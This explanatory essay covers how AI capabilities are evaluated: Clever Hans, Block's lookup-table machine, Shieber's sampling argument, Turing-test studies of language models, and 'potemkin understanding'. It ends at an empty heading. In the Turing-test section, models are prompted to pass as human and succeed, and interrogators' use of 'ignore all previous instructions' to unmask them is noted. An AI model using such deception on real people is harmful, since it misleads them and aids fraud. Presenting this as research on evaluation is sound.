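# Testing Whether an AI System Really Has a Capability, and Why the Absence of Blind Spots Is Hard to Prove

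## What would it mean to fake a capability?

Capability evaluation is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what an AI system can and cannot do. Developers and regulators use its results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and firms use them to judge whether it could take over a piece of work. The usual method is to give the system questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. A system can score well on such a test by remembering the answers, or by using a trick that happens to work on those questions. It can also outdo every human at a task and still fail on some kind of input that nobody thought to try. Psychologists were studying misleading successes like these more than a century ago, and their best-known case was a horse called Clever Hans.

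### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse belonging to Wilhelm von Osten, who had trained him by methods meant for developing human reason. In 1904 Hans became famous in Germany for doing sums, reading clocks and recognising playing cards, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof. That September a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none. The commission was right, because von Osten believed Hans had these abilities and did not knowingly give him any signals.

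In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the test that exposed the horse. He varied between trials whether anybody present knew the answer. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to tap the sum, which no person there knew. Hans got 3 of 31 right. The two men repeated each problem immediately, this time knowing the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31. With numerals on cards, he got 8% right when nobody could see the card and 98% when the questioner knew the number.

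Varying whether the questioner knew the answer settled whether the horse could add. A horse that can add needs only the two numbers, so it should do equally well either way, while a horse that takes its answers from people should fail when the questioner doesn't know the sum. In ordinary performances the questioner always knew the sum, so both accounts predicted a right answer, and more such performances could not have decided between them. Pfungst also switched back and forth between the two conditions, which ruled out the possibility that the horse failed because it was tired or upset.

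Pfungst then looked for the signal. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when large blinders blocked his view. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and noticed that he bent forward very slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked his head up slightly when the taps reached the expected number, which stopped it. Finally, Pfungst made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times.

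"Tap until the head goes up" is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but not across the whole task. Hans's public shows were false passes, meaning good scores from a system without the ability tested. Nobody had to intend deception for this to happen, and a system can fake a capability, in the sense that matters here, without intending to deceive.

A horse that had memorised a few hundred sums would have passed Pfungst's controlled test, in which nobody knew the answer. Pfungst overlooked this when he wrote that correct answers under those conditions could only come from a rational process and would end the examination. Hans's failure was enough to refute the claim that he could add, but success would have ruled out only one rival explanation. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, takes the case as a model in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities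 in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. She advises thinking of the other strategies that could produce the observed behaviour and designing a control experiment for each, which she thinks people who evaluate AI largely neglect to do.

Pfungst evaluated the horse behaviourally, judging it only by its outputs on inputs he chose. He did not need to look inside the horse, because the suspected shortcut depended on something in the courtyard that he could remove. A memorised answer is harder to remove because it is stored inside the system.

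### Success if the system tried

Most of these systems today are built on language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and scores every possible next token. A program uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

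The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks every token at random will, very rarely, produce a flawless answer to any given question, but nobody would say it is able to answer the question. A claim that a model has a capability therefore has to cover a range of inputs, and it means little until somebody specifies that range.

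"Tried" needs defining, since Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that a model has intentions. They count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. To check this, they vary the input and see whether the output changes when, and only when, the variation matters to the task. Suppose somebody tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If they then ask for 24 + 34, it still answers 57, so it was not adding.

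This definition could let an evaluator who favors a model dismiss its failures as lack of effort, because Harding and Sharadin tell evaluators to judge a model only on the answers where it was trying. They recognize this risk and say that evaluators should decide in advance how to test whether the model was trying, and should put little trust in a verdict based on the few answers that remain.

The definition also requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. These include the wording of the question, the way the program picks tokens from the scores, and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. All of these can change a test score considerably. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, therefore want every evaluation to state exactly which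 system it tested and with what settings, tools and budget. Under this definition, success in one set-up is enough to show that a model can do something, but a model that fails in one set-up might still have succeeded in another.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a creature has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with a native English speaker who knows the verb "swim" but says "swimmed" by accident. Similarly, most people get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar of each clause.

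Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't understand gravity. Yet in experiments, they stared measurably longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. They dropped toys because they had poor control of their hands, so judging them by the dropping alone would have produced a false fail, a bad score from a system that has the ability tested. But subjects sometimes still fail after researchers allow for such handicaps. Researchers who suspected that only the lack of a suitable vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking raised one, Nim, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone argues that after a fair test of this kind, we can more safely conclude that the competence is missing.

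False fails are fairly common with language models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The two kinds of error can also occur together. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models puzzles about abstract patterns, sometimes as text and sometimes as images. The share of correct answers overstated the models' competence on the text versions and understated it on the image versions. No single correction, such as lowering every score a little, would have fixed both errors.

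### Three ways to add

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a simple enough task to show exactly which systems a test can tell apart. Three systems might attempt it. The first is a lookup table, which stores the correct answer for each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible inputs. The second follows a faulty rule that ignores carrying. It adds the units and writes down only the last digit of the total, then adds the tens and puts that total in front. The third follows the procedure taught in school and carries correctly.

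| Question | Lookup table | Rule without carrying | School procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 27 + 35 | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| 123 + 456 | no entry | 579 | 579 |
| 127 + 235 | no entry | 352 | 362 |

The faulty rule is right whenever the units add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, and so of 5,500 of the 10,000 sums. It would get full marks on a worksheet for pupils who have not yet learned to carry. The other 4,500 sums are a blind spot, a kind of input on which a system fails even though its success elsewhere suggests it would succeed. This one is easy to find, because the rule has less than one chance in 150,000 of correctly answering all of twenty questions drawn at random from the whole range. On any sum that needs a carry, the rule's answer differs from the school procedure's, and if the sum is within the range, it also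 differs from the table's.

The rule passes Harding and Sharadin's check for trying, because its output changes whenever one of the two numbers changes and stays the same when the question says "plus" instead of "+". It therefore counts as a system that tries to add and often fails. The check can expose an output that has nothing to do with the numbers, but somebody still has to mark the answers to the right questions to learn that the adding is faulty.

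The table and the school procedure, by contrast, give the same answer to every question within the range, so no test confined to that range can separate them, even one that asks all 10,000 questions. A question from outside the range, such as 123 + 456, can separate them because the table has no entry for it. A tester who can't ask such questions has to examine how the system works to find out which of the two is answering. Harding and Sharadin concede the general point that a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that match in behaviour under all conditions.

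They would probably accept that the table can add numbers up to 99. In their example, a man called Kevin seems to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has merely memorised the vases in the test, his score is no evidence of skill, but if he has memorised every Ming vase, they think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. That seems right, and it means that the table can add numbers up to 99, so its perfect score is a false pass only if it is taken to show that the table can add in general.

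### Three meanings of "genuine"

Someone who still feels that the table is not *really* adding is using a different standard. "Genuine" can mean at least three things: success over the whole range of a task; success reached by the right kind of process, such as carrying rather than looking up the answer; or efficient learning, the capacity to pick up a new task from little experience. The AI researcher François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on the third.

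A system can meet any one of these standards and miss the others. The table succeeds over its whole range, but it has no real process and will never learn anything. Somebody who understands carrying but loses track halfway down a long column has the right process but does not succeed reliably, and may be slow to learn anything new. A bright child who has never seen a plus sign would fail every question today but may need only an afternoon to learn addition. A mechanical adding machine meets two of the standards, because it carries correctly and is always right within the limits of its wheels, but it cannot learn even subtraction from examples. Two people who disagree about whether a model can genuinely do mathematics may agree about every score but be applying different standards.

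The standards also require different evidence. A tester can judge success over a range from outputs alone, and can check all of them if the range is small enough. To measure efficient learning, the tester has to give the system new tasks and count how much experience it needs. The right kind of process is the hardest to establish, because outputs are only indirect evidence of it. Philosophers have discussed this standard at length. They have imagined a lookup table large enough to hold a conversation and used it to argue against the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether questioners can tell it from a person.

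But process matters to an engineer too when the range is too large to check completely. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to twenty digits, so a tester who has tried a few thousand must infer how the system will do on the rest. If the system carries digits, its success on sums with many carries in a row is a good reason to expect success on similar sums. But if it looks up each answer separately, a right answer to 27 + 35 is no evidence that it will get 27 + 36 right.

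## Can questioning expose a machine that has only memorised answers?

Nobody can check every possible conversation either. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, and the machine passes if interrogators identify the person no more often than they would by guessing.

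Turing set no official length or pass mark for his test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his figures of five minutes of questioning and a 70% chance of a right identification were part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000. In a 1952 radio discussion, he added that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that jurors could not just answer "machine" every time. He meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary.

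### A machine that stores every conversation

In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, noticed that a machine could pass the Turing test without thinking if it held a ready-made response to every possible input. The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism".

A person can type only so much in an hour, so an hour-long test has a finite number of possible conversations. Block imagines programmers who write one sensible reply to every possible opening message, perhaps the reply his fictional Aunt Bertha would give. For each opening and reply, they write a reply to every possible second message, and they continue until the conversations fill the hour. During the test, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. Because it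 matches the whole conversation and not just the last message, it can answer "What did I ask you a minute ago?" as well as Aunt Bertha could.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that such a machine would have to store timings as well as words. A person would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so an interrogator could detect a machine that answered both at the same speed. The trick also depends on a fixed time limit, since a table built for a one-hour test has no entry for minute 61. Interrogators must not compare notes either, because two who typed the same messages would get identical replies.

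Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compared it to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else thought up. Yet the machine can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator types within the hour, so it doesn't need luck. Block therefore thought that no description of behaviour, however complete, could define intelligence. He defended what he called psychologism, the view that behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of internal information processing produces it.

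Someone who asks only what the machine can do has less reason to object to it, since it can hold an hour's conversation, just as the lookup table for addition can add numbers up to 99. But it could not continue past the hour, and Block's argument implies that an hour of questions can't distinguish it from a more flexible system that could.

### Drawing questions at random

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thinks questioning can, in practice, expose a machine that has only memorised answers. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a tester can rule the machine out with a tiny chance of error, provided the machine is small enough to fit inside the universe.

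Shieber takes his model from interactive proofs, a method in theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim through questions and answers. One example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Peter claims that two huge graphs have different structures, which Victoria can't check herself. She secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the labels on its points and asks Peter which graph she started from. If the structures differ, Peter can always tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both graphs equally well and he can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty right answers should convince Victoria even though Peter hasn't shown her a proof. Shieber offers this as an analogy and doesn't claim that a Turing test meets the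 mathematical definition.

In a Turing test, the tester has to infer from success in a sample of conversations that the machine would also succeed in conversations nobody tried. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, the red region is very unlikely to cover less than half of the board.

To make this exact, he sets two thresholds. The first, t_l, is the share of all possible inputs that a machine must handle to count as having the general ability, and he takes 1/2 as an example. The other, t_s, is the share of the sample that it must get right to pass, for which he takes 3/4. A false pass is then a machine that can handle less than half of all inputs but gets more than three quarters of the sample right. If the tester draws k inputs independently, and every possible input has the same chance of selection,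 the probability of a false pass is below

e^(−ck), where c = (t_l − t_s)² / (2(1 − t_l)).

The formula comes from counting wrong answers. A machine below the first threshold should get at least k/2 answers wrong on average, but to pass it must get fewer than k/4 wrong. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, says that the chance of falling so far short of the average shrinks exponentially as k grows. With Shieber's thresholds, c = (1/4)² / (2 × 1/2) = 1/16, which gives these bounds:

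| Conversations sampled (k) | Bound | Chance of a false pass is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | e^(−6.25) | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | e^(−18.75) | about 7 in a billion |
| 1,000 | e^(−62.5) | about 1 in 10²⁷ |

For k = 300, Shieber gives the chance of a false pass as 1 in 10¹⁰, both here and in a shorter article, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). His formula gives a chance about seventy times larger. He adds that at 1 in 10¹⁰ nobody would expect a single false pass even after testing as many subjects as there are people. That conclusion still holds because the formula overstates the chance. A machine that can handle exactly half of all inputs has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of getting three quarters of 300 right.

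### Running out of storage

Sampling deals with machines that pass by luck, such as one that types at random. Block's machine doesn't rely on luck, so Shieber needs a further argument, about storage.

Storing answers to the questions actually asked would take little room, but a machine facing questions drawn at random can't know which answers it will need. If it passes, then by the sampling argument it can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations of the tested length. There are 2ⁿ possible conversations of n bits, so a table that covers half of them needs 2ⁿ/2 entries. A machine with B bits of storage therefore can't pass by pure lookup once conversations are much longer than log₂ B bits.

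The largest possible value of B is the storage capacity of the universe. Shieber divides space into the smallest volumes in which quantum theory might allow a bit to be stored, about 10¹⁰⁵ to the cubic metre. Multiplying by a volume of 10⁷⁹ cubic metres gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, because much of each word is predictable from what came before. So 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say at 200 words a minute.

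The length of conversation needed to rule out a memorised table depends on the logarithm of the universe's storage capacity, so large errors in the physics have relatively little effect on it. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation would need to last about four minutes. Shieber regards 10¹²⁰ as a more accurate limit, which reduces the length to about 80 words. McDermott reaches a similar conclusion by counting the messages an interrogator could type. Even if messages contain at most 85 words, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common, there are about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ of them. The table would need a reply to each just for the first turn, but the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful.

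For a real system, a tester can use its actual storage size. The largest version of Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 43. By Shieber's reckoning, a pure lookup table of that size would run out after about nine words of conversation, so a model this large that sustains a five-minute chat isn't retrieving the whole chat from a table.

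The proof only convinces someone who knows that the tester followed the rules. If the machine's makers learn the questions in advance, they need to store only those answers. Shieber says researchers in his field distrust published transcripts because a developer can steer a demonstration towards topics the program handles well. The machine must also answer without outside help. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly on both boards without being any good at chess. A machine that relayed its messages to a hidden person would pass a Turing test in much the same way.

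### What a small program would have to contain

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that limits on what any machine can compute prevent computers from matching human mathematicians. Aaronson replies that people exchange only a finite number of bits, which he generously puts at 10²⁰, before deciding that somebody is conscious. A finite table could list every possible conversation of that length with the right next reply, and a computer can in principle run any finite table. So limits on what is computable are not enough to show that machines cannot pass the Turing test. A sceptic would have to argue that any program able to pass needs an impossible amount of time or memory, as the table does because its size grows exponentially with the length of the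 conversation. Aaronson knows of no good evidence for that.

Aaronson also considers a program that passes despite being far too small to be a lookup table. Some philosophers say such a program must contain representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, since nothing else could explain how so small a program does so much. Aaronson finds this argument very interesting but won't commit to the view that a program could be conscious *because* it is small. A tester can draw the more modest conclusion that any small system succeeding over a huge range must reuse some of its parts for different inputs, which at least makes it reasonable to look for general rules inside it.

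McDermott disputes the claim that such a machine has only the intelligence of a toaster. He starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is intelligent. Since the program will run for only an hour, somebody could gradually replace its calculations with stored results until only a table was left. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, routinely do something similar on a small scale when they write out the steps of a loop one after another to save time. The replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which the intelligence would disappear. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

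That inference seems hasty. Taking grains off a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference, and intelligence might disappear in the same gradual way. But his argument does show that "it's only a table" leaves out an important fact, where the table came from. If actors wrote all the entries, McDermott thinks the interrogator is talking to the actors after a delay. If somebody derived the entries from a working model of a mind, that model did the thinking in advance. The interrogator can't distinguish these histories by asking questions within the hour either.

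### Correct answers per bit

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) proposes a way to measure the contrast between small programs and huge tables. It defines a system's intelligence density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs the system can produce, divided by the number of bits needed to describe the system. Outputs are independent if knowing one gives almost no help in describing another.

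A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in total, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities, because storage grows with the number of entries while the logarithm grows much more slowly. Choi calculates that a version of Block's machine limited to 100-word conversations would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The school method for long multiplication needs the single-digit table plus about 100 bits of rules, and those 800 bits cover numbers of any length. Its density is about 6.6n/800 for numbers of n digits, so it passes 8 at a thousand digits and has no upper limit. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same size, and that it is memorising if the description has to grow with the number of outputs.

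This neatly describes what is wrong with Block's machine, but it doesn't detect shortcuts. The faulty addition rule from the previous section, which never carries, also has a short, fixed description. On sums of two twenty-digit numbers, it is right only when none of the last nineteen columns needs a carry, which happens about once in 86,000 sums. But there are 10⁴⁰ such pairs of numbers, so the rule still gets about 10³⁵ sums right, and that count keeps growing as the numbers get longer. Its density, the number of answers it produces for its size, therefore grows without limit even if only correct answers count, and by Choi's criterion it would know how to add. A tester also needs to know what share of the answers are right.

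### What Shieber's reply leaves open

The same rule shows that a system can be far more than a lookup table and still lack a real command of the task. Block suggested a hybrid machine with a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like the ones in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple hand-written rules. In McDermott's example of such a trick, an interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with one slot for the name needs a single branch. A thousand stored sentences, each with three blanks that any of 10,000 words can fill, cover 10¹⁵ different messages. Shieber's storage argument doesn't work against such a system, because the system doesn't store its answers separately.

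McDermott objected that nobody had listed tricks that would make the table small enough and still let it pass. He added that if tricks include programming techniques in general, then any program is a bag of tricks. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a slightly longer ELIZA would pass. A tester still has the harder problem of deciding whether a compact system's rules are the right ones, which can't be settled by its small size.

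Shieber's conclusion also covers only most inputs. With his example threshold of one half, the rule that never carries has a "general capacity" to add numbers up to 99, because it gets 55% of those sums right. It would almost certainly miss his pass mark of three quarters, but a system that fails on one input in ten would almost certainly reach it. Raising the thresholds helps but requires more questions. If a machine must handle 99% of all inputs and get 99.9% of the sample right, the tester needs about 5,100 questions, instead of about 330, to push the bound down to one in a billion. Even then, the machine may fail on one input in a hundred, and ruling out rarer failures takes far more questions.

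In practice, the weakest assumption is probably that the tester draws questions evenly from all possible questions. Shieber points out that interrogators can choose each question based on earlier answers, and that this could in theory expose a bad system much faster than random sampling. But interrogators also have habits, and if they all keep to a few familiar topics, their verdicts are little evidence of how the system handles other topics, however many interrogators take part. Researchers have now run enough Turing tests to show what interrogators actually ask.

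### Language models take the test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two experiments at the University of California San Diego, one with 126 psychology students and the other with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time, then had to say which was the person after at most five minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

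Every language model received a prompt telling it that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, a longer version told the model to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered ELIZA, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

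The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. The researchers replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human.

| System | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
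|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, all three models passed, since interrogators did no better than chance at telling them from humans. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA fell clearly below 50% among the students, but the shortfall among the Prolific participants was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5's weights were the same in both conditions, so its rise from 36% to 73% came entirely from a paragraph of instructions. An evaluator who had tried only the plain prompt would have wrongly recorded a fail.

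### What passing shows

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views of results like these. Some people think that language models have passed and are showing signs of intelligence, some think that they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

It is hard to deny that the models can pass for a person in the standard short test, a brief text chat with a stranger. In every game, the interrogator compared the model directly with a real person who was also trying to seem human. Interrogators had little trouble identifying ELIZA as a machine, so they were not guessing throughout. The ability to pass for a person this way has obvious uses for fraudsters.

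The case for intelligence is much weaker. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style when explaining their verdicts. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model that displayed everything it knew would have done worse. GPT-4.5 without the persona could answer a vast number of questions that ELIZA could not, yet it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, so the test was not ranking the two systems by intelligence.

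Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a system fits interrogators' expectations of people and defies their expectations of machines. This explains why interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they could tell the two apart, but they were usually wrong about which was human.

The games also fall well short of the even sampling that Shieber's argument requires. Small talk is a narrow part of conversation, and the models' training text contains a great deal of it. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried an instruction like "ignore all previous instructions". Few did so, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the unusual messages improved accuracy or whether sharper interrogators happened to use them. Still, the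 pattern is what one would expect if the models were less convincing in the kinds of conversation that most interrogators never tried.

A later test gave interrogators more time and a less widely used language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected Finns to spot the model because its training data would contain relatively little everyday Finnish. The interrogators' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Those who relied on language were wrong more often than right, often because they assumed that colloquial Finnish came from a person.

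The researchers at the Finnish universities gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had said that the earlier models were better at appearing human than at working out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently managed both. But 36 games are too few to show that judges performed at chance, because the results are also compatible with judges being right nearly two times in three. The researchers counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, so the small number of games made passing easier.

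Segersven and Henttonen think the outcome depends as much on the judges as on the machine. They describe an earlier test in which the judges were rock climbers. The model got the facts right and used climbing slang fluently, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Judges who had never climbed might not have thought to ask about either.

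## Why can a system pass an exam without the ability it measures?

An examiner who knows a subject can ask far more searching questions than a stranger in a five-minute chat, but still only a tiny share of the possible ones. A school algebra exam contains a few dozen questions, and most people accept the result as evidence of how a candidate would do on thousands of others. This usually works for human candidates because people tend to make mistakes in a limited number of ways.

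### How people go wrong

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes the mistakes children make in subtraction. Brown, VanLehn and their colleagues had used diagnostic computer programs to analyse thousands of tests, and had traced many of the errors to "bugs", small faults in the procedure a child follows. One bug is to borrow from the next column every time, perhaps because every example in class needed it. Someone who knows a child's bug can predict which questions the child will get wrong and even the digits of the wrong answers. After several thousand tests, new bugs had become rare. Brown and VanLehn use the term "star-bugs" for imaginable bugs so absurd that experts agree no child will ever have them.

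Physics students also share mistaken beliefs. According to Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, they arrive with commonsense ideas about motion that mostly conflict with Newton's laws, and ordinary teaching barely changes them. The multiple-choice test of the same name uses this by including many wrong options that match ideas students hold (Maries and Singh, 2013). A student who thinks that a lorry pushes harder on a car in a collision than the car pushes on the lorry will find that answer among the options and choose it.

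Many of the mistakes people make have not been catalogued. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, made four of the inventory's physics questions open-ended, and many of the answers matched none of the printed options. An exam can still work without a complete list of mistakes, because it only has to separate students who understand from students who don't. It fails if some misunderstanding leads to the right answer on every question. Rebello and Zollman found similar percentages of correct answers in both formats, so the unlisted ideas do not seem to have helped students pass.

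### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. Let X be the set of all statements relevant to a concept, such as every possible sum with an answer attached. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each statement valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of statements for which the following holds:

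if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, a person who gets all the keystones right must have understood the concept. Suppose, for example, that people add two-digit numbers in only three ways. Some carry correctly, some never carry, and some always carry a 1 into the tens column. Two sums are then enough to pick out those who can add:

| System | 23 + 34 | 27 + 35 |
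|---|---|---|
| Person who carries correctly | 57 | 62 |
| Person who never carries | 57 | 52 |
| Person who always carries | 67 | 62 |
| Machine with two stored answers | 57 | 62 |

If the exam had only one of the two sums, someone using one of the faulty rules could pass. Even with both, a machine can pass if it has stored only these two answers, or if it carries from the units but never from the tens. The examiner did not guard against these methods because no person in the example adds that way.

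A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone right but its interpretation still differs from f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Mancoridis and colleagues say that an exam designed for people is a valid test of language models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack, but training on text doesn't obviously guarantee even that. A model might have the equivalent of a star-bug, which no examiner would think to check for.

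A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample from the same pool, for the statistical reasons Shieber relied on. But it isn't safe to infer that the model can use the same knowledge in other ways, which is usually what people reading the score want to know.

### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often that step fails, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models released in 2024 or early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct.

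The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. They classified examples, for instance by deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme. They generated examples under constraints, such as a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best. And they edited examples, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The "potemkin rate" is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts the model had defined correctly.

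| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of numbers differ for classification because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that 1 would mean performance no better than chance. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the doubling made the numbers look bigger. The complaint is fair for classification, since a reader could take 0.55 to mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. But the critic also halved the figures for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Two models had a rate of 1.00 on the game theory generation task, with a standard error of zero, because they got every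 question wrong.

The same critic objected that people also memorise definitions they can't use. Physics courses provide good evidence of this. In 1998 David Hestenes reported that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory college course, while results on the Force Concept Inventory showed that fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. So by the formal standard, stating a definition is often not a keystone even for people.

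Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions without a mistake. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would meet it only about 35% of the time.

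The study had no human comparison group, and many people who know the definition would get some of its tasks wrong. One task is to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that contains a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. For the psychological biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three hired psychologists about a Reddit post, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The models got 31% to 41% of those classifications wrong, compared with 9% to 27% in game theory, where mathematics determines the answers.

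Some individual failures are still hard to imagine in a person. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then acknowledged this when asked. The experiment strongly supports the conclusion that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. But without human results, we can't tell from it how much worse they were than people.

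### Models that mark their own answers

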